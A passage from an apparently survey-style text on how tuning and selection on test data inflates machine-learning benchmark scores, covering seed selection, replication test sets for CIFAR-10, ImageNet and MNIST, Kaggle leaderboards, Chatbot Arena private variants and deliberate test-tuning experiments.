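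This explains why developers of deep networks consult held-out data so often, but it does not show that each use of the data leaks more information. As Fregonara and colleagues noted, test labels affect only the developer's choices, which are few and act on the whole network. A choice among thirty settings conveys only about five bits, and no learning rate corrects the network's answer for one particular test image without changing any of its answers for the other 9,999.

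Choosing the best of even a few settings can substantially inflate the score if the test set is small. RTE, a GLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, has 277 validation examples. At 70% accuracy the standard error is 2.8 points, so the best of 50 equally good models with independent errors would score about six points above its true accuracy.

### Lucky seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce networks with different scores. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. The accuracies averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, where all runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights, the gap between best and worst was about half a point. Picard writes that the field treats differences of this size as significant enough to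 justify a publication. Few researchers search through seeds deliberately, but every small change to a model also changes the random outcome, so trial and error is an implicit search. Picard compares the size of his scan to the number of submissions the major computer vision conferences receive each year, which is over 10,000.

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, varying only the seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and some exceeded 95%. Jordan divided the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some seeds intrinsically produced better networks, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average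 on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The reason is that the networks make nearly independent errors. About 36% of them classified one particular test image correctly and 61% another. If success on one image were unrelated to success on the other, 21.97% would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. A network's score therefore behaves like the average of 10,000 biased coin flips, one for each image. If a share εᵢ of the networks gets image i wrong, the variance of the score is

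(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Both are well below the usual standard error of about 0.23 points at this accuracy, because nearly all networks get the easy images right and luck affects only the uncertain ones. The best of 100 seeds would score about 0.37 points above average. Jordan estimates that the variance in population accuracy is about twenty times smaller than the variance in test scores, so only about a twentieth of that gain would carry over to new images.

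For ordinary image classifiers, then, almost all of the gain from choosing the seed by test score is inflation, though the gain is only a few tenths of a point. Jordan did, however, find real differences between seeds when training was very short, when the test images came from a different source than the training images, and when fine-tuning the larger version of BERT. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined a stricter measure, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes will not alter the network's answer. Across seeds, the correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for Mars Frost, another image collection.

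Picking the best of many BERT fine-tuning runs can produce a gain that is partly real and partly inflated. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, varying only the seeds that set the new final layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. The best of 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, about seven points above published results for the same model. Part of this gain is real, because some runs fail and do little better than always giving the most common answer, and picking by score avoids them. One set of starting weights was also the best on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth, which would be an unlikely coincidence if starting weights did not matter. But seven points on RTE is only 19 examples, and the runs were scored on the same data used to pick the best one. For the smaller BERT model, whose seeds barely differ in quality, Jordan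 concludes that any gain from picking the best seed would only be overfitting to the validation set.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) nevertheless recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. He classified 85 papers in language research and found 12 that used seeds to select a model, a use he calls safe. His advice is compatible with Jordan's results if researchers select the model on validation data and compute the final score on a separate test set. With a stable training procedure, tuning the seed only wastes computing time.

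Other kinds of models can also vary between training runs. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured leakage on 2,047 tabular data sets (data in rows and columns) without using deep networks. The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Reporting the best of 100 seeds instead of the average added 0.026 to the AUC of random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. It added nothing for logistic regression, because that method reaches the same solution from every seed.

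### More checkpoints and costly safeguards

A developer who trains thirty networks for 90 epochs and scores each one after every epoch has 2,700 candidates instead of thirty. If all of them were equally good and made independent errors, the expected inflation on 10,000 images at 95% accuracy would rise from 0.45 to about 0.77 points. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same network and early ones are usually worse. When Wightman and colleagues compared 100 seeds, they still avoided taking the best of the last few checkpoints because they expected choosing a checkpoint this way to have an effect similar to selecting a seed.

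Dodge and colleagues recommend scoring models more often during training. They found that scoring a model ten times per epoch led to higher best validation scores than scoring it once at the end. Over three epochs and 625 runs, this means scoring 18,750 checkpoints on 277 RTE examples. More frequent scoring can catch a network at a point where it really is better, but it also gives more chances for a lucky score.

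Nested cross-validation would remove the resulting bias. The developer sets aside one fifth of the data, chooses the settings by cross-validation on the rest, scores the winner on the held-out fifth, and repeats this for each of the other fifths. With five inner folds and thirty settings, this takes 750 training runs. The longest recipe for ResNet-50 in *ResNet strikes back* takes 4.6 days on a machine with four GPUs, so 750 runs would take more than nine years on that machine. Even ordinary cross-validation often takes too long for model selection within a time budget, according to *Don't Waste Your Time* (Bergman, Purucker and Hutter, 2024).

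A separate validation set avoids the same bias without extra training runs, but it uses up labelled examples. Developers with over a million labelled photographs can spare 10,000. Researchers at a hospital with recordings from fifty patients have little data to spare, so they may be tempted to use the same held-out recordings to decide when to stop training and to score the model.

### Comparisons with other kinds of model

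*Amplified Early Stopping Bias* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim that deep learning worsens the problem. Its experiments on simulated and real data used cross-validation both to choose when to stop training and to estimate performance. On random data, where no model can do better than chance, the estimated AUC could exceed 90%. The overestimate grew with network depth and was especially severe on small data sets, which are common in work on physiological signals.

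Picking the best checkpoint on each held-out fold can produce such a score even when the model is guessing. Suppose each fold contains five positive and five negative examples. The AUC of a guessing model then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If the researcher picks the best of thirty independent checkpoints in each fold, the selected AUCs average about 0.89. With fifty examples of each class per fold, they would average about 0.62. Real checkpoints are not independent, but a deeper network may change more from one epoch to the next, which would make its checkpoints closer to independent.

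The result on depth compares networks only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they leak more than other models that train step by step. Roth found that using the test score to decide when to stop training such models added only 0.008 to their AUC on average. However, his data sets had a median of about 1,900 rows, and the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast between their results to deep learning.

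*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) offers a better comparison, because its data include networks and other models tuned under the same conditions. It examines whether tuning leads to a worse choice of model, which is a different problem from an inflated score. During a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the amount by which the current leader's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any earlier leader. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final one has 16%. The overtuning is one percentage point, and the relative overtuning is 0.2, because the search lost one of the five points it had gained. If the relative overtuning is above 1, the final setting has a higher test error than the first.

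Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, using a separate test set to estimate the true error. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had brought almost no improvement. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and 10% had relative overtuning above 1.

One of the collections allows a controlled comparison of four learning methods: Elastic Net (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), a small neural network called Funnel MLP, and two programs that build sequences of decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost. Each method was run with three metrics, three data set sizes and four ways of validating, with ten repetitions on each of ten data sets. This makes 14,400 runs in total, each with 500 random settings. The table shows the methods' estimated effects relative to Elastic Net. Regret is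 the gap in test performance between the chosen setting and the best of all those tried. The last two columns are in hundredths of the metric's unit (percentage points for accuracy).

| Method | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning, where it occurs | Extra inflation | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Funnel MLP | 3.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| XGBoost | 3.8 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
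| CatBoost | 5.0 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The neural network does worse than the linear model in every column, but CatBoost overtunes more often and more strongly than the network, and its scores are more inflated. The network comes last only on regret. The relative measure may be unfair to the tree methods, since it can exaggerate the harm when there is little to gain from tuning.

The other collections do not produce a consistent ranking. In two of them, neural networks were more prone to overtuning than boosted trees. In a third, CatBoost and the networks were both worse than the rest. FCNet, LCBench and PD1, the three collections that contain only neural networks, showed very little overtuning.

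On small tabular data sets, deep networks leak more than a penalised linear model, but so do boosted trees, so this evidence does not show that deep networks are worse than other flexible models. Adaptive search also did less damage than the worst case allows. Schneider and colleagues examined two programs that use earlier scores to choose the next setting. Compared with random search, these programs made some overtuning slightly more likely but reduced its size by about a quarter.

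Tuning by AUC instead of accuracy doubled the odds of any overtuning. Tuning by log loss, which scores the predicted probabilities instead of just the final answers, raised the odds by a quarter but cut the size of the overtuning by more than half.

The amount of data mattered more for inflation than the learning method. With 500 examples, a fifth of them held out for validation, and accuracy as the metric, the estimated inflation for Elastic Net was 3.0 points. Using 5,000 examples instead lowered it by 2.6 points, and repeated cross-validation lowered it by 2.8. Both reductions were larger than the difference between any two methods. Roth's results for seeds follow the same pattern. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.137 to the AUC with 50 rows of data and 0.005 with 10,000.

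## What fresh test sets, competitions and leaderboards showed

The tuning experiments described so far each followed one developer or one search program. On a public benchmark, thousands of researchers keep whatever scored well and build on one another's networks over many years, and nobody can count the comparisons. Researchers can still estimate how much this inflates scores by testing the same models on data from the same source that nobody has used for selection. Several groups did this between 2018 and 2020, mostly for image classifiers and Kaggle competitions.

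### A second test set for CIFAR-10

The creators of CIFAR-10 took its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords, and left many suitable ones unused. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a second test set of about 2,000 images from the same collection. They traced every original picture to its keyword and matched the keyword proportions in the new set, because the class names don't show which kinds of picture are most common. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for instance, is "stealth bomber". One author chose candidates by following the instructions given to the original student labellers, and another checked them, as the original researchers had. They removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 pictures and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was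 complete.

All 30 published models tested did worse on the new images, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The accuracy of the widely used VGG and ResNet networks fell from about 93% to about 85%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best network's lead over a standard ResNet grew from 4 points to 8, which suggests that severe leakage was not the main cause of the drop.

Recht and colleagues then tested several explanations for the drop. Sampling error on 2,000 images is only about 1.2 points either way. About 800 of the original test images had near-duplicates in the training set, but these could explain at most one point of the drop. That count uses a broader criterion than Barz and Denzler's figure of 3%. Re-tuning the learning rate and two other settings of a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.25% to 85.84%. If the old settings had suited only the old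 test images, re-tuning should have recovered much more of the lost accuracy.

Their cross-validation experiment tests most directly for leakage. They divided the 50,000 training images into five parts, retrained three networks on four of the parts plus the official test set, and scored them on the fifth part. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, compared with 93.0% on the official test set. The other two networks also scored slightly higher on every part than on the official test set. If years of selection had tailored these designs to the official 10,000 images, the networks should have scored lower on other images from the same collection. The images were not completely fresh, since developers had trained on them while choosing the designs, but developers had not chosen the designs mainly by how well they scored on these images.

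Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images differ slightly from the old ones in a way that makes them harder, although people can recognise them without trouble.

### Why a steep line speaks against leakage

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added newer CIFAR-10 networks and built a second test set for ImageNet. They attributed the drop in a model's score to three causes: inflation of the old score, any difference between the old and new image sources, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error accounts for at most about a percentage point. The other two causes can't be separated using a single model's scores.

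Comparing many models helps, because later ones are the product of more rounds of selection on the same test set. Suppose a new network beats an old one by two points on the original images, and one of those points comes from leakage. On fresh images of equal difficulty its lead shrinks to one point. If this happened throughout the field, a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy would flatten towards the top. Recht and colleagues found straight lines with slopes above one:

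- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set was therefore worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

Harder images can produce such a slope by themselves. Most good networks get nearly all the easy images right, so an easy test set hardly separates them, and a harder one spreads them out. In the paper's simple model of this, every image has a difficulty, every network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. If difficulties follow a normal distribution and the new images are harder by a constant amount, every network's accuracy drops by the same amount on a scale that converts accuracies into standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). The last column of the table applies this to CIFAR-10,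 using a drop of 0.47 on that scale, the value that fits ResNet-110.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Predicted from harder images alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 72.3 |

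A single number reproduces all six results to within a point, without assuming any leakage. The calculation also indicates how much leakage could go undetected. If one point of the best network's 98.4% were inflation that ResNet-110 did not share, the best network's predicted score would fall to 93.0%, well below the measured 95.5%. Extra inflation of a few tenths of a point would go undetected, because scores on 2,000 images are uncertain by about a point. A larger amount would also go undetected if newer networks were also better at classifying hard images.

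The comparison cannot detect inflation that is the same for every model. If leakage had added three points to each score, the line would shift downwards without changing its slope. Recht and colleagues concede this and say that ruling out uniform inflation would probably take a new test set drawn at random from the same pool as the original.

### A bias in the new ImageNet images

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set with photographs from Flickr. They showed each photograph to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the intended class. They chose 10,000 photographs with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the original set. Accuracies were 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

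The result depended heavily on which photographs they chose. When they took only photographs with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, accuracy dropped by an average of 3.2 points. When they took the most frequently selected photographs in each class, accuracies rose by 2.1 points. All of these photographs came from the same pool and had correct labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. They compare it to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and look identical to a trick coin, but it will land heads only about half the time over the next ten flips. The Flickr candidates were on average harder to recognise than ImageNet photographs, which had already passed a similar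 selection. A candidate that eight out of ten workers accepted was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same result to owe its votes to luck. The mistake is similar to picking the luckiest of many networks and trusting its score, except that the researchers were selecting images.

Engstrom and colleagues checked this by having 40 new workers judge each photograph. The original workers had selected the old images 71% of the time and the new ones 73%, but the new workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. The original data showed the same bias. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the votes noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

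They then estimated what the accuracies would have been if the two sets had matched. Reweighting the new images by the new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 votes are noisy, and a standard correction for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Their most detailed method, which models the true selection frequencies directly, left a drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. This remaining drop could come from leakage, from other differences between the photographs, or from biases that the method ignores, such as some workers being more willing than others to accept any picture. If these estimates are right, leakage on ImageNet could account for a few points at most, and probably less.

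The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. A slope of one still means that progress on the original images carried over in full, but at the lower end of the margin, 0.92, about 8% of it would not have. Accuracy on the original images rose by 26 points between AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and the best network in the study, so about two of those points would not have carried over.

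### The lost MNIST digits

The handwritten digits of MNIST came closer to the random draw that Recht and colleagues wanted. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in 1994 but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed all 60,000 from the original scans held by NIST, the US standards agency. They worked out forgotten details of the image processing by adjusting their program until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. A network tested on their copies of the official 10,000 digits had an error rate of 0.81%, against 0.82% on the originals, so the copies were good enough for the purpose.

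No one had used the other 50,000 digits in 25 years of MNIST research. The table gives error rates for models trained on the MNIST training set.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 (%) | Error on the recovered 50,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
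| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Every model did slightly worse on the recovered digits. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 changed places in the ranking, and the difference between them is too small to matter on either set. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people feared, and they attribute the stable ranking to researchers comparing classifiers on the same digits.

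Even the small differences may not all be leakage. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 digits, so if these happened to be a little easy, every error rate would be too low. The official set was also not a perfectly random sample. Half of it is tidy digits written by only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, and the other half was written by high school students. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit by a vote among the most similar training digits, has few settings to tune, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points. However, the neural networks' error rates rose by 24% to 43% of their original values, compared with 8% for k-nearest neighbours, so some leakage is possible.

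### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions mostly avoid the problem of unequal difficulty, because the organisers usually split the test examples at random between the public leaderboard and the private final scoring. Roelofs and colleagues used the difference between a submission's two scores to estimate how much the public score was inflated. They studied 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, covering many kinds of data and model, so the results apply well beyond image classifiers. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy.

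In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores were nearly equal across the whole range. One of these competitions asked participants to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy. It received 24,532 submissions and had 59,657 public test examples. Among the top tenth of submissions, public scores were about a point higher than private scores. On a test of that size with binary labels, a single participant who used all 24,532 submissions for the boosting attack would gain about 20 points. In a speech recognition contest, the top submissions scored about a point higher on the private examples than on the public ones.

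Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of leakage in a finer analysis. For each submission, they calculated how often randomly dividing its mistakes between the two parts would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Gaps unlikely to arise by chance were more common than expected. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is consistent with teams adapting to the public scores. But many teams submit similar models, so the gaps are not independent evidence. With nearly 200,000 test examples, as in the insurance contest, even a gap of half a point is unlikely to be chance.

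Averaged over all submissions, the gap in most accuracy competitions lay within two points of zero and was about as often negative as positive. In five competitions the public scores were too high by a larger amount, and all five had a flaw in their test data:

- In a contest on detecting the surface under a robot, the organisers confirmed that the division into public and private examples was not properly random.
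- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people.
- One contest had just 90 public test examples.
- Two others had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

It is easy to overfit a small public set, and a small private set mainly makes the final score unreliable. The gap in these competitions also shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have made it largest, so Roelofs and colleagues do not count these competitions as examples of leakage. Nearly all the large gaps occurred in competitions run for university classes, which probably receive less quality control than contests with prize money. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive choices, but they call for broader evidence before treating this as a rule.

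Kaggle results may also understate overfitting to the test set on research benchmarks. Kaggle participants know the public score will not decide the prize, so they have good reason to distrust it and rely on their own validation data. A researcher who publishes the benchmark score itself has less reason to be careful.

### A test that needs no new data

In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) looked for leakage using only the original test images. Their method shifts each correctly classified image by a few pixels, looking for a version that the network misclassifies. It then computes a second estimate of the error rate from the shifted images, giving less weight to a misclassified image if several originals could have been shifted into it. If the network is independent of the test set, this estimate and the ordinary error rate have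 the same expected value. If selection has fitted the network to the exact test images, its advantage on those images should be smaller on the shifted versions, and the two estimates should differ.

The first version of the paper, from March 2019, reported such a difference for CIFAR-10. Werpachowski and colleagues trained a VGG-like network 1,250 times and averaged the results, to separate the effect of the design from the luck of individual runs. If the design were independent of the test set, the probability of a difference as large as theirs would be at most about 3%. Four versions of another architecture, Wide ResNet, gave probabilities between 1.4% and 3.3%. The same test detected no such difference on the second CIFAR-10 test set built by Recht and colleagues. However, it also lost most of its power on equally small samples of the official test set, so the contrast between the two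 sets is weaker evidence than it appears.

The CIFAR-10 result then disappeared from the paper. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper in 2019, a referee still praised the "strong evidence" of overfitting to CIFAR-10. The published abstract of *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* mentions only ImageNet, where the method found no overfitting to the test set. According to a footnote in the later text, the method assumes that a slightly shifted image is as likely to occur as the original, which excludes data sets with centred objects, such as CIFAR-10. The first version had tried to get around this by enlarging and cropping the images.

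Neither result settles much. The CIFAR-10 finding depends on an assumption that the researchers later judged unsuitable, and it indicates only that some dependence exists, not how many points it adds to a score. On ImageNet, the method seems too weak to find leakage of a realistic size. The network had certainly fitted the training images, and the method detected overfitting to them using all 1.27 million, but not using a sample about as large as the test set.

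### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models that opened in 2023, has no fixed test set. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. New prompts arrive every day, which should make the leaderboard hard to overfit, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could still distort it. They studied 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after suspecting that the site showed one of those models too rarely.

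"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena's operators let certain companies test many unreleased variants under false names and publish only the one they preferred. In one month before the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the site. The version on the public leaderboard could also differ from the one available to customers.

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, that each is compared 3,000 times with opponents of the same strength, and that there are no ties. The standard error of each win rate is then 0.9 percentage points, and the highest of the 27 win rates will on average be 51.8% by luck alone, although every variant's true rate is 50%. Real variants differ in quality, so a company that tests 27 of them will usually also find one that voters truly prefer. Singh and colleagues confirmed, with simulations and by submitting their own variants,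 that choosing the best of several raises the published rating.

Their other main finding is that companies had unequal access to data. Companies receive the prompts and votes from comparisons that involve their models, and the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. On some days a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Singh and colleagues estimate that 19.2% of all the data went to Google, 20.4% to OpenAI, and 29.7% to 83 models with downloadable weights combined. To measure how much such data help, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of prompts from the same site, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

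This gain is much larger than luck among 27 variants could produce. It is not inflation as defined here, because a model trained on Arena data does answer Arena prompts better and would continue to do so on new ones. As fresh votes came in, the score of a variant that had merely been lucky would gradually fall, while a model trained for the site would keep its advantage. Only tests on prompts from another source can show whether that model is also better at anything else.

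Singh and colleagues told the operators in November 2024 that some models were shown more often than others. In December the operators published a policy that promised to show all models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report still seeing disparities. They want the operators to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Companies could still promote their luckiest variant under these rules, but readers would know how many others it had beaten. The advantage from data would remain unless the operators showed models at more equal rates, which Singh and colleagues also recommend.

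## Experiments that tune on the evaluation data on purpose

A fresh test set reveals leakage only after it has happened, and its examples may be harder than the old ones. Researchers can avoid both problems by causing the leak on purpose. They tune the same models once on validation data and once on test data, keep everything else equal, and compare the scores.

### The Delft experiment

Fregonara and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, ran such an experiment with 36,000 trained models because they had found that published code often tunes on test data. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (short signals modelled on handwritten digits), and the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). On each benchmark, they ran the following procedure 30 times for each of eight architectures.

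1. Draw a new training set at random from the labelled examples, and divide the leftover examples into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed.
3. Train a model with each combination and score it once on both sets.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.

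They measured the gap in test accuracy between the two winners. If the validation winner gets 93.7% of the test images right and the test winner gets 93.9%, the gap is 0.2 points. The gap can never be negative, because the test winner has the highest test score of all 30 models.

On average, this gap equals the inflation in the test winner's score. The validation and test sets have the same size and come from the same source, so the two winners have the same population accuracy on average. The validation winner's test score is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, so the amount by which the test winner outscores it on average is due to luck.

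| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Gap across the eight architectures (points) | Average gap | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 1.8 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 2.1 |

The average gap is between half a standard error and one standard error on every benchmark. Thirty equally good models with independent errors would produce a gap of two standard errors. The observed gap is smaller because some settings are clearly better than others and tend to rank first on both sets. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs the gap was exactly zero, nearly always because the same model ranked first on both sets.

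Fregonara and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on the second test set that Recht and colleagues had built. The test winners lost their advantage there, averaging 86.12% against 86.16% for the validation winners. Choosing directly by the score on those 2,000 images gave 86.55%, a gain of about 0.4 points. That gain is more than three times the original gap, but the standard error is also more than three times as large because the set is smaller and harder, so the gain is again about half a standard error.

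Tuning hyperparameters on test images raises scores much less than training the weights on them. When Fregonara and colleagues trained the networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, every architecture reached 100%, 4.6 to 7.7 points above its validation-tuned score. Tuning hyperparameters on the same images produced at most 2.4% of that gain, and the share was at most 9.6% on any benchmark. Lucky seeds explain only part of the gap between test-tuned and validation-tuned scores. In their analysis of which hyperparameters drive this gap, the seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the total effect, less than the learning rate on every benchmark.

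### Noise and rankings

For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned score. The largest ratio of gap to standard deviation was 1.25, for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on RTE. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is no worse than ordinary experimental variation. But averaging several runs reduces that variation, which raises scores as often as it lowers them, without reducing the gap, which only raises them. Part of the variation also comes from drawing new test examples for every run, which never happens on a public benchmark with a fixed test set.

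The rankings are more reassuring. Three language models on RTE show why it matters whether everybody tunes on the same data:

| Model | Tuned on validation data (%) | Tuned on test data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 68.53 | 70.45 |
| ALBERT | 68.35 | 70.03 |
| BERT | 67.85 | 69.60 |

If only BERT's developers tune on the test set, BERT overtakes both rivals, though it is no better than before. If all three teams do so, each model gains between 1.7 and 1.9 points and the original order returns. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival when they alone were tuned on the test set. When every model was, the order changed in only two places, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. Both changes were between neighbouring models whose scores differed by much less than the variation between runs. The best model was the same on all five benchmarks.

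These rankings use averages over 30 runs, and few studies can run that many. Within single runs, tuning every model on test data reversed an average of 3.6 of the 28 pairs on MRPC and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. However, two validation-tuned runs with different data splits disagreed on more pairs, 7.2 on MRPC and 2.5 on CIFAR-10. The stable order on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence because the eight networks were so far apart in performance that only one could overtake another, even with the unfair advantage.

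A researcher who tunes properly is therefore at a disadvantage when comparing results with published test-tuned scores. Fregonara and colleagues want authors to disclose test tuning so that others can compare scores tuned the same way. Such comparisons are fair only if the teams also searched about equally hard. Every model in the experiment got 30 attempts, but a team that tried 300 settings would gain more than one that tried ten, and the models' ranking could change.

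### What random search leaves out

The experiment's main limit is that it used random search, which chose the 30 settings without using any scores. The models therefore count as fixed in advance, and the strong guarantee for such models applies. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that manual tuning, or a program that uses earlier scores to choose the next setting, could produce larger gaps. They reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 settings and larger data sets, and the gap stayed small relative to the noise, but they still used random search.

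They also scored each model only once on each set, so their experiment leaves out choosing a checkpoint by test score. It covers only image and text classifiers, and 30 runs is the minimum for the statistical comparison they used. In an earlier version, a master's thesis on only MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, Fregonara and colleagues concluded that consistent test tuning "does not invalidate" benchmarks. In the paper, which has more evidence, they changed this to the more cautious "may not".

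### Climbing the drug-discovery leaderboards

Drug companies need to know how the body will absorb, distribute, break down and excrete a candidate molecule, and whether the molecule is toxic. The Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of data sets, runs 22 leaderboards for models that predict these properties, known as ADMET, and anyone can download the test answers. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a competitor could climb the leaderboards by tuning on those answers. Several of the researchers work for Receptor.AI, which develops such models itself.

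They used LightGBM, a program that builds sequences of decision trees, so the experiment does not test deep networks. In the honest version, they first added groups of molecular features one at a time, keeping those that helped most in cross-validation on the training data. They then used a program to tune the hyperparameters. In the deliberately overfitted version, they ran both steps on the test data. Both steps used earlier scores to choose what to try next, which the Delft search did not do.

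The models not deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while the overfitted ones did so on 10, including five first places. On liver injury, overfitting raised the AUC from 0.860 to 0.942 and moved the model from 16th place to 2nd. On one measure of how fast the liver clears a drug, the model rose from 14th to 1st. On bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, it stayed in 21st place. Even the count of 2 is slightly inflated, because Koleiev and colleagues used the best rank among three versions of each model, which amounts to selecting by test score.

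As in the Delft experiment's unfair comparison, one competitor tuned on the test set, while its rivals had mostly tuned in other ways. The gains are much larger than in Delft, perhaps because the search was adaptive and chose the model's inputs as well as its settings. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

Koleiev and colleagues also found the fault in two real entries by another developer. A wrong function call had split the full data set again before tuning, which put test molecules in the validation data. With the error corrected, one entry fell from 1st place to 3rd and the other from 2nd to 8th. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports on a separate audit of 51 data sets, which found conflicting labels and overlap between training and test data that can also change which algorithm appears best.

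### Research agents that overfit their own validation scores

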